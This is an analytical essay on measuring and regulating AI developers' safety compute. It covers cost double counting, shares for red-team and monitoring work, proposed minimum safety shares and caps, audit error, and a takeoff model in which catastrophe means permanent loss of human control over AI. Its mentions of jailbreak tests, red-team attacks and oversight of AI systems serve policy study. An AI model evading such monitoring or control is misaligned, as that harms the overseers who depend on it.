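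*LPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents that operate computers notice risks while planning long tasks. More capable models generally scored higher on safety, especially among proprietary models, but capability didn't guarantee safety. Open-weight models still took unsafe intermediate steps and relied on unverified assumptions. The scores exclude attempts in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so they cover only attempts with a clear verdict.

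*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a much weaker relationship between capability and safety when it compared models from the same organisation. The average correlation was −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and the sign varied between organisations. This is evidence against a general rule that more capable models score as safer. However, only six organisations had the four or more models needed for the comparison, and a correlation based on so few models is unreliable.

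The choice of models can also change the result. One correlation in the same study was −0.45 for the original 21 models, +0.07 for 19 models added later and −0.16 for all 40. Half of the 22 models tested for jailbreaks refused every request on one benchmark, so it couldn't be used to compare them.

A test can correlate strongly with capability and still be useful for safety. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon should track capability, because a more knowledgeable model is more dangerous. The developer can use the result to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards, but can't present a higher score as evidence that the model has become safer. A weak correlation doesn't show that a test measures safety well, since a badly designed test may correlate with nothing.

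These studies compare scores, not GPU-hours, so they can't show what share of a test's cost belongs to safety. They do show that a benchmark's name is a poor basis for classifying its cost. The hacking tests could reasonably count as a safety expense even if their scores rose with general ability. The classification depends on who used the results and whether the developer would have run the tests without a safety reason.

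### Red-team transcripts that become training data

A developer may begin a job for one purpose and later use its output for another. Suppose a red team attacks the example model with 10¹¹ parameters and produces 100,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each. This takes 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and about 2,250 GPU-hours, as much as one run of the 10,000-task suite. The developer then corrects the answers in 5,000 transcripts where the attack succeeded and trains the model on them, using another 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

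The red team ran the attack as a test, but it is no longer purely diagnostic once the transcripts become training data. The European Commission's guidelines don't address this change of use and can be read in two ways. If the rule for private synthetic data applies to the whole collection, the developer counts all 100,000 transcripts, for a total of 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP including the training. The developer could instead count only the 5,000 transcripts it trained on, for a total of 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, arguing that it generated the other 95,000 to test the model and would have done so anyway.

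The first total is almost six times the second, but even the first is 0.008% of the model's training compute. The choice between them would matter more for a developer that routinely turned long agent tests into training data. Running the 71 hacking tasks takes up to nine times as much compute as the red-team exercise, and a large collection of successful attempts could be valuable for training.

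The change of use can also cause double counting inside the company. The red team may report the 2,250 GPU-hours as testing while the data team reports them as data generation. Keeping one record for the job and noting its later use there avoids this. Dean and Larsen propose a log with a "Feeds into training?" field for customer inference and internal inference, but not for monitoring jobs, although a monitor's verdicts can affect training too. Someone would have to update the field when a team reuses old transcripts, perhaps months after the job ended.

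If the developer uses the transcripts to train its next model instead, the compute used to generate them counts towards that model's total under the synthetic-data rule. The total for the model that the red team attacked does not change.

Reuse also adds a cost that both teams might leave out of their reports. Training a model on the transcripts teaches it how to respond to those attacks, so the red team has to write new ones to test how it handles attacks it hasn't seen.

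### One test claimed for several models

Developers often release several variants of one base model, like the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3. Suppose the example developer tests the base model once, using 2,250 GPU-hours, and then releases five variants. If each variant's documentation lists the full test, a reader who adds the figures gets 11,250 GPU-hours. The developer can cite the test as evidence about all five variants but can count its 2,250 GPU-hours only once.

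Dividing the cost equally gives each of the five variants 450 GPU-hours. If the developer later releases a sixth, the figure falls to 375, even though nobody has run another test. Listing the test once for the whole family is simpler. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) similarly note that models separated by a small amount of fine-tuning often behave alike, and that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families instead of individual models.

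They add that such models don't always behave alike. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, for instance, so a result for the base model may not apply to every variant. If the developer repeats 500 of the 10,000 tasks on each of the five variants, it uses about 560 more GPU-hours, which belong in the total because these are new tests.

Training compute can be double-counted in the same way. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that builds a model from existing weights should include the compute used to train those weights. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each of five variants needed another 10²³. Each variant then has a total of 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the right number to compare with the 10²⁵ threshold. Adding the five totals gives 3.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer used only 6.5 × 10²⁴.

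### Audit credits and the price of delay

Free credits for outside auditors can be counted as spending by two organisations. The developer may report them as money spent on audits, while the auditor records them as a donation and then as the cost of its evaluation. For the 10,000-task suite, the credits would be worth $32,000 at typical token prices. Adding the two organisations' evaluation spending gives $64,000, but the chip time cost only about $4,500. The developer may also count the same GPU-hours in its inference total.

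When a company combines its subsidiaries' accounts, it removes sales between them so that they don't inflate the total. A study of audit spending across the industry could treat credits the same way, by counting the developer's chip cost and the assessor's own spending on staff and equipment. The token price would still be useful for showing what the assessor would have paid without the credits.

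METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as audits, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A developer that counted every token it gave METR as audit support would therefore overstate its spending on audits.

Delays cause a different kind of double counting, because people can price lost time in several ways. If the fifty tests described earlier run on the halted training cluster, the $225,000 of chip time they use is also the rent for the 2.4 days of delay, so adding the two counts the same $225,000 twice.

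Lost revenue does belong in the sum. At the $150,000 a day assumed earlier, and with the successor on time, it adds $360,000, for a total of about $585,000. One check for double counting is whether one cost would remain if the other disappeared. If the chips were free, the developer would pay no rent but would still lose the revenue.

### Rules for shared work

Accountants often have to divide a joint cost, which is the cost of one activity that produces several results. A sawmill that cuts logs into boards and sawdust buys each log only once, and no measurement can show how much of the price belongs to the boards. Accountants therefore divide the price by a convention, such as the weight or sales value of each product, and different conventions can give very different answers. The divided costs are useful for financial reports but a poor guide to whether to make a product, because the log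 costs the same either way.

Accounting rules for American charities offer a closer parallel to dual-purpose safety work. A charity may send a letter that both gives health advice and asks for donations. It can assign part of the cost to its health programme only if the letter meets tests of purpose, audience and content. Otherwise it generally has to report the whole cost as fundraising. The rule exists because charities like to report low fundraising costs, just as AI developers may like to report high safety spending.

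In the ledger, 7 units serve only safety, while 1 unit of tests and 4 units of graders are shared. The table shows safety's share of R&D GPU-hours under different rules.

| Rule | Shared tests counted as safety | Graders counted as safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One primary purpose for each workload | 1 | 0 | 8% |
| Any safety use makes it safety work | 1 | 4 | 12% |
| Any capability use makes it capability work | 0 | 0 | 7% |
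| Equal split between uses | 0.5 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Only spending that safety added | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Shared work on its own line | Shown separately | Shown separately | 7%, plus 5% shared |

Each workload can be assigned one primary purpose, based on why the developer started it. This method is easy to understand, and the totals add up because each GPU-hour has only one label. Dean and Larsen's log has one entry per workload, and the entry for a monitoring job identifies the workload it monitors. An analyst could therefore link the cost of monitoring to a training run without counting it twice.

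When each workload is labelled by its main purpose, a developer can overstate its safety spending by bundling jobs together. A workload with 6 units of safety work and 4 units of capability research would count as 10 units of safety work. Smaller workloads leave less room for this, but a single test can still serve both purposes.

Dean and Larsen reduce the problem by counting any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar approach. Because they want a definition for limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, they consider it much worse to miss work that speeds up AI progress than to include some that doesn't. They point out that counting everything a company does as capability work would be simplest,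 but it would prevent companies from using their remaining compute to improve safety.

A strict rule makes relabelling harder, but it can discourage useful work. A company with a limit on capability compute might avoid a promising safety method because the method also makes the model follow instructions better. The rule also understates safety effort if much of it has commercial benefits. It suits a limit on capability research better than a comparison of companies' safety spending.

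Splitting by use is designed to answer how two teams should share a bill. An equal split is the simplest version, but there is no particular reason to think each purpose is responsible for half. The developer could instead use stand-alone costs, meaning what each team would have paid without the other. Suppose graders that only scored rollouts would have cost 4 units, while a separate monitor would have cost 2. Safety's part of the 4 shared units would then be

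4 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 1.3 units

and its overall share would be 8.8%, compared with 9.5% under an equal split. The formula gives teams a reason to exaggerate. If the safety team said that it would otherwise have built a monitor costing 12 units, its part would rise to 3 units and the overall share to 10.5%.

Counting only what the developer would not otherwise have spent shows how much safety adds to its costs. This is the best basis for estimating the burden of a new testing requirement. In the ledger, safety added 7 units, because the product team would have run the shared tests anyway and the training runs needed the graders.

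The answer depends on which work we assume the developer would do first. Suppose it would have run the shared tests and built the 2-unit monitor even if it had no other use for them. Safety would then account for 1 unit of the tests and 2 of the graders, raising its share to 10%. Outsiders can't observe what a company would have done, so a developer that wants to look burdened can claim it would have tested very little. Under this method, a company that tests out of habit also gets less credit than one that tests only because regulators insist, even if they run identical tests.

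Casper and colleagues favour the rule described earlier, which counts everything except pure risk reduction, and would make the developer justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check. They accept that difficult cases are inevitable, but the report would show regulators where the developer had made a judgement.

Listing shared work on its own line lets readers see the range of possible answers. In the ledger, 7% of R&D compute goes only to safety, and another 5% serves both safety and capability. Safety's share is therefore between 7%, the strict measure, and 12%, which includes all compute with some safety use.

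Dean and Larsen's example of a company-wide disclosure has a separate line for customer traffic that the company later trains on, which makes up 2% of total compute. They define this traffic as a subset of serving customers, listed at 19%, but also include it in the 66% for capabilities. The categories add up to 100% only if the 19% leaves out the 2%, so even a separate line needs a note about which totals include it.

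A developer could misuse the shared line by putting ordinary work into it. Moving 20 units of routine fine-tuning there would widen the range to 7–32%, too wide to be of much use to readers. A short description of the largest shared projects would help, but auditors would still have to look for false labels.

How much spending is counted twice also matters for policy. Gan models a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, with every unit going to exactly one use. In the model, committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety research also advances capability. Before fixing the shares, regulators would therefore want to know how much safety work also advances capability.

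### Costs that nobody records

Attempts to avoid double counting can leave some spending uncounted. In the ledger, the training manager may leave out the 5 units of tests and monitoring, expecting the safety team to report them, while the safety team leaves them out because they belong to the training budget. The reports would then show 25 and 3 units, a total of 28 instead of 33. Comparing both reports with the cluster's total GPU-hours would reveal the gap.

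Waiting time is easy to miss for a similar reason. Dean and Larsen count downtime and chips held in reserve separately, as idle compute. If a training cluster stands idle while other chips test a checkpoint, the team may log the wait as downtime and only the test as safety work. Suppose such waits took 1 of the 67 units listed in the ledger as other R&D. Safety would then have cost 9 units, though the team reported 8.

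Costs can also go uncounted when one model learns from another. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, but Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model whose outputs V3 learned from. DeepSeek didn't report R1's development costs either. Adding R1's full cost to V3's would count the pretraining of V3's base model twice, because DeepSeek built R1 on that base model. A joint account for the two models would include each run once.

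Staff time is probably the largest cost that a compute account omits. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development, which makes sense for a compute threshold but leaves out much of the cost of safety work. Counting only GPU-hours would omit about 90% of the cost of the four-month outside assessment described earlier.

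## Minimum safety shares and how a compute account can be checked

Several proposals from 2026 would require frontier developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety, or would cap the share they spend on making models more capable. Under either kind of rule, whether a company complies can depend on how its work is classified. In the ledger of 100 units, safety's share of R&D GPU-hours ranged from 7% to 12%, depending on how the developer labelled shared tests and graders. With a 10% minimum, the developer would comply under the generous labels but not the strict ones, even though its chips did the same work.

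The choice of labels could also be worth a lot of money. If half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to R&D, as assumed earlier, each percentage point of R&D compute cost about $50 million. A company of that size that fell three points short of a minimum safety share could move about $150 million of compute a quarter from other research to safety, or it could close the gap by reclassifying some graders as safety compute.

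### Minimums, caps and triggers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests that developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. It would rise once the arrangement produced safety progress without too much capability progress.

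Auditors would check that the developer had published the results and, with some exceptions, the code, so they wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A developer that used this compute for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Developers could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

Research is easier to publish than evaluation and monitoring work. The AI Futures Project mentions better monitoring as one use for safety compute, but a developer can't easily publish the rollouts a monitor reads or the questions from a hacking test it wants to reuse. Auditors could approve redactions case by case. Any safety work kept private without their approval would have to share the remaining 5% with all capability research.

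Dean and Larsen would cap capability research instead. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a year's delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. In their example, a company cuts capability R&D from 64% to 19% of its GPU-hours. Customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, while safeguard classifiers and other R&D each rise from 4% to 11%. These three uses all grow by a factor of about 2.7, but a company could also comply with the cap by giving all the freed compute to customers.

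No single line in this account shows safety's share. Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse, have their own line. Evaluations count as internal inference, which Dean and Larsen divide between capabilities and safety. "Non-capabilities R&D" covers any research with minimal effect on capabilities, whether or not it makes models safer. The boundary between capabilities and safety is also inconsistent. Work with "any positive capabilities effects" counts as capability work, but internal inference counts as safety if it has no "significant" effects of that kind. A hacking test that helps the product team slightly could therefore count as either.

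The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for a simpler requirement, which would take effect at 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines benchmark results. The strongest public model at the time of ptd's main example scored 169. ptd bases the 25% on nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of capital costs.

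The 205-point figure comes from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and from the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points. The gap is about seven or eight doublings, so Chernobyl-scale damage would correspond to a score of roughly 203 to 208. ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because it concerns money spent on building a plant, not a share of computing. The headline demand for "25% compute for safety" doesn't specify whether evaluation and monitoring count, so a company couldn't tell how much new work it would have to do.

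The think tank IFP also favours a conditional rule, but ties it to risk. IFP would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to other uses, such as serving customers and developing applications.

Starting in April 2027, California's SB 27, a bill introduced on 8 December, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI R&D, though it doesn't yet give a percentage. From July 2027, the state's emergency services office could also set a minimum share for safety. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) supports the bill but warns that developers could choose the measure that suits them, because the bill counts operations and lets each company decide how to count them.

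A company's figure could change by many percentage points depending on whether it counts the operations its chips could have performed or the operations they did perform. Suppose R&D and customer service each use half of a company's GPU-hours, on identical chips, but R&D runs at 20% utilisation and customer service at 30%. R&D's share is then 50% of possible operations but 40% of actual operations.

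### From job logs to a public figure

Dean and Larsen offer the most detailed method for producing a share that outsiders could check. It starts with a database of every workload the company runs, measured in GPU-hours. The database has four types of entry: R&D, inference for customers, internal inference, and monitoring. Each entry records who ran the job, on which type of chip, and when. R&D entries also identify the code, the datasets, and any AI agents that the job started or that started it. The other entries record the model and the tokens it processed.

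Inference and monitoring entries normally also include a transcript, unless the text is covered by zero data retention, an agreement under which the company doesn't keep what a customer sends. Auditors can see how much computing a job without a transcript used, but they can't read what the model was doing.

The company then converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose a safety team uses 100,000 hours on H100s and a capabilities team 100,000 hours on a newer chip. Safety's share of the two teams' total is 50% in raw hours, 29% if each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, and 20% if it counts as four. Either ratio could be reasonable, since a chip's advantage may be larger in generating text than in training. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

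Next, AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of the method and an estimated error rate. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure, which also lists any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

The company would also describe a number of its non-capabilities projects, for example 30, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a fraction f of that compute were really capability work, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions concerned such work would be

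1 − (1 − f)³⁰

A random draw of 30 descriptions has a 96% chance of including at least one for mislabelled compute if a tenth of the compute has the wrong label, but only a 26% chance if a hundredth does. Repeating the draw every two weeks for a year gives 780 descriptions, which would almost certainly include at least one such case even if only a hundredth is mislabelled. Readers would still have to recognise the wrong label from a description that the company wrote.

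Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and moving them as soon as possible to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial reports. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers themselves.

### How accurate an audit has to be

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company under a cap would gain from doing more capability research than it reported, so it would have a reason to exploit weaknesses that hardly matter in a voluntary disclosure. They single out two errors that can occur without deliberate deception: leaving out work done on someone else's compute and misclassifying capability work. They recommend that companies state explicitly that they do neither.

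Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, an audit could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. This figure is a forecast, not a measurement from a real audit, and they say they aren't very confident in any given detail of their proposal. Its practical value also depends heavily on the denominator.

| Reported share of total compute | True share if the error is 6 points of total compute | True share if the error is 6% of the category |
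|---|---|---|
| Capability research, 15% | 9–21% | 14.1–15.9% |
| Safety research, 25% | 19–31% | 23.5–26.5% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, 4% | 0–10% | 3.8–4.2% |

With an error of six percentage points, an auditor could still distinguish a company that spent 15% on capability research from one that spent 64%, but could not distinguish a 4% share for other research from zero. A cap or a large minimum is therefore easier to enforce than the 5% minimum the AI Futures Project would start with.

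In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) writes that a stronger audit has to confirm both that the compute auditors can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs both checks, including plans that only delay the use of new models or require safeguards, because a company could otherwise break the rules on hidden chips.

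An inventory of chips helps auditors find hidden compute. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours available over two weeks. If the log, including idle time, adds up to 32 million, 4.8% of the compute is unexplained, which is more than the non-capabilities R&D line in Dean and Larsen's example. But an inventory doesn't cover chips that the auditor doesn't know about, or work that another company does and passes back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations. To check compliance, it suggests giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee, protecting whistleblowers and, as a further option, installing devices that monitor data centre networks.

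Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 would not require independent verification of companies' compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Before then, the regulator would have no power to audit them.

### Itemised reports and rival estimates

A job log records what a company ran, but not why it put a job in one category instead of another. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that would supply these reasons by requiring companies to justify each exclusion.

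The same format would work for a safety share. An auditor could go through the ledger and strike out the unit of tests that the product team also used. If a company published only "8%", the auditor would have nothing specific to dispute.

Erben and colleagues describe another check, which compares the chip-based estimate of training compute with the one based on parameters and tokens. If the chips appear to have performed r times as many operations as the model's size and data can explain, the unexplained share is

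1 − 1/r

If the two methods differ by a factor of ten, 90% of the operations are unexplained. A discrepancy that large would expose a developer that reported 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 10²⁵. But the methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average even when nobody is hiding anything, which leaves 29% of the operations unexplained. Hidden work that made up 6% of the total would produce a discrepancy of only a factor of 1.06.

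The comparison can help verify whether a model crosses a legal threshold, but it can't verify how a company divided its compute. Moving a job from "capabilities" to "safety" changes neither the number of operations the chips performed nor the size of the model, so better measurement wouldn't solve the problem. Erben and colleagues also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, which are better suited to finding undeclared work.

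### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Extra safety compute has to come from another use. Gan compares two possible sources in a model of a single developer during an 18-month "takeoff". The takeoff begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The developer initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator chooses the shares to minimise the probability of a catastrophe, defined as permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator can't take more than a set amount of service away from customers or delay any milestone by more than 12 months.

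Capability research has diminishing returns. Its pace is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses, so halving its share cuts the pace by 29%. That delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger, and the rate of learning, relative to the rate at a 5% share, is

½ + ½ · √(s / 5%)

Here s is safety's share of compute. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from studying models the developer has deployed.

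Taking compute for safety from customers leaves every capability milestone on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also exposes people to each generation of models for longer. With safety at about 15% of compute, Gan finds that moving another unit to safety from research removes 25% more danger than moving one from customers. But it makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when capability research ends.

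The better source therefore depends on how much of that compute customers can use. If they would receive more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff, they would lose so much by waiting that they should give up the compute for the extra safety work themselves. If they would receive less, some of that compute should come from capability research.

This threshold depends on how much service the regulator allows customers to lose and on the starting allocation. It rises as the permitted loss grows, because each further cut hurts customers more. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, cutting it does less harm than cutting customers' service, even if customers could use all the compute it frees. Dean and Larsen's example company is at that point. Gan calculates that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. That would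 put the company above 64%, but the comparison is only approximate because those uses include safety work and free services as well as capability research.

Diverting up to 11.5% of customers' service to safety work during the takeoff cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. This assumes the developer does relatively more of the work early, when the knowledge can still protect against most of the later danger. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, so these results depend on that judgement and aren't estimates of the real risk. Starting from 25%, the same policy lowers the probability to 14%.

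The comparison of funding sources assumes that safety work doesn't advance capability. If it does, the same shares lead to a different pace of progress and a different loss of service, so a regulator that doesn't know the size of the effect can't tell which shares are acceptable. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25% for safety would help capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research. That would double the effective research share from 5% to 10% and, by Gan's square-root rule, speed up progress by 41%.

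Gan also assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce every allocation. An audit error of six percentage points would weaken this assumption considerably. If a company reported using 15% for capability research but used 21%, its research would be 18% faster than the regulator believed.

### Objections to spending targets

Spending more on safety doesn't necessarily make an AI model safer. Even in Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% increases the rate of learning by only 62%. A real company could gain less, since it could easily meet a minimum share by running unnecessary tests.

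The AI Futures Project accepts much of this objection. It considers compute shares an imperfect proxy for risk. A fixed share also slows progress most at low capability levels, when extra time is least valuable. Under its preferred system, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and keep it below a limit, which would reward precautions that use little compute. But such estimates are subjective, and companies would press the assessors for favourable ones. Compute shares are easier to verify and to apply equally to every company. Regulators could also adjust the minimums as they learned how fast capabilities were advancing.

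Targets also give companies a reason to relabel capability work as safety work. Publication removes some of this incentive, and a broad definition of capability work makes relabelling harder. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works after companies reframe their projects to avoid it, and on which reasonable experts would mostly agree. If that proves too difficult, they suggest counting even narrow safety work towards the capabilities total. This would make a cap easier to enforce, but safety teams would have to compete with capability teams for the same limited compute. It also wouldn't work for a minimum safety share, which requires a separate definition of safety work.

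Companies can also object that disclosure would reveal commercial secrets. A single annual percentage reveals little, but fortnightly figures could show when a large training run began, because safety's share of compute would suddenly fall. Publishing the figures a few months late would make them less useful to competitors, but would also make it harder to catch a breach quickly.

Auditors need far more detail than the public, but companies can show it to them without publishing it. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of the checking, since an auditor can wipe the systems' memories afterwards. The project's minimum for transparent safety research creates a harder problem, because the most useful experiments may involve the company's latest models and production code. If publishing the results would expose that code, the company has a reason to run its safety experiments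 on less valuable models and code. Allowing more redactions would make the research more relevant but would also make capability work easier to hide.
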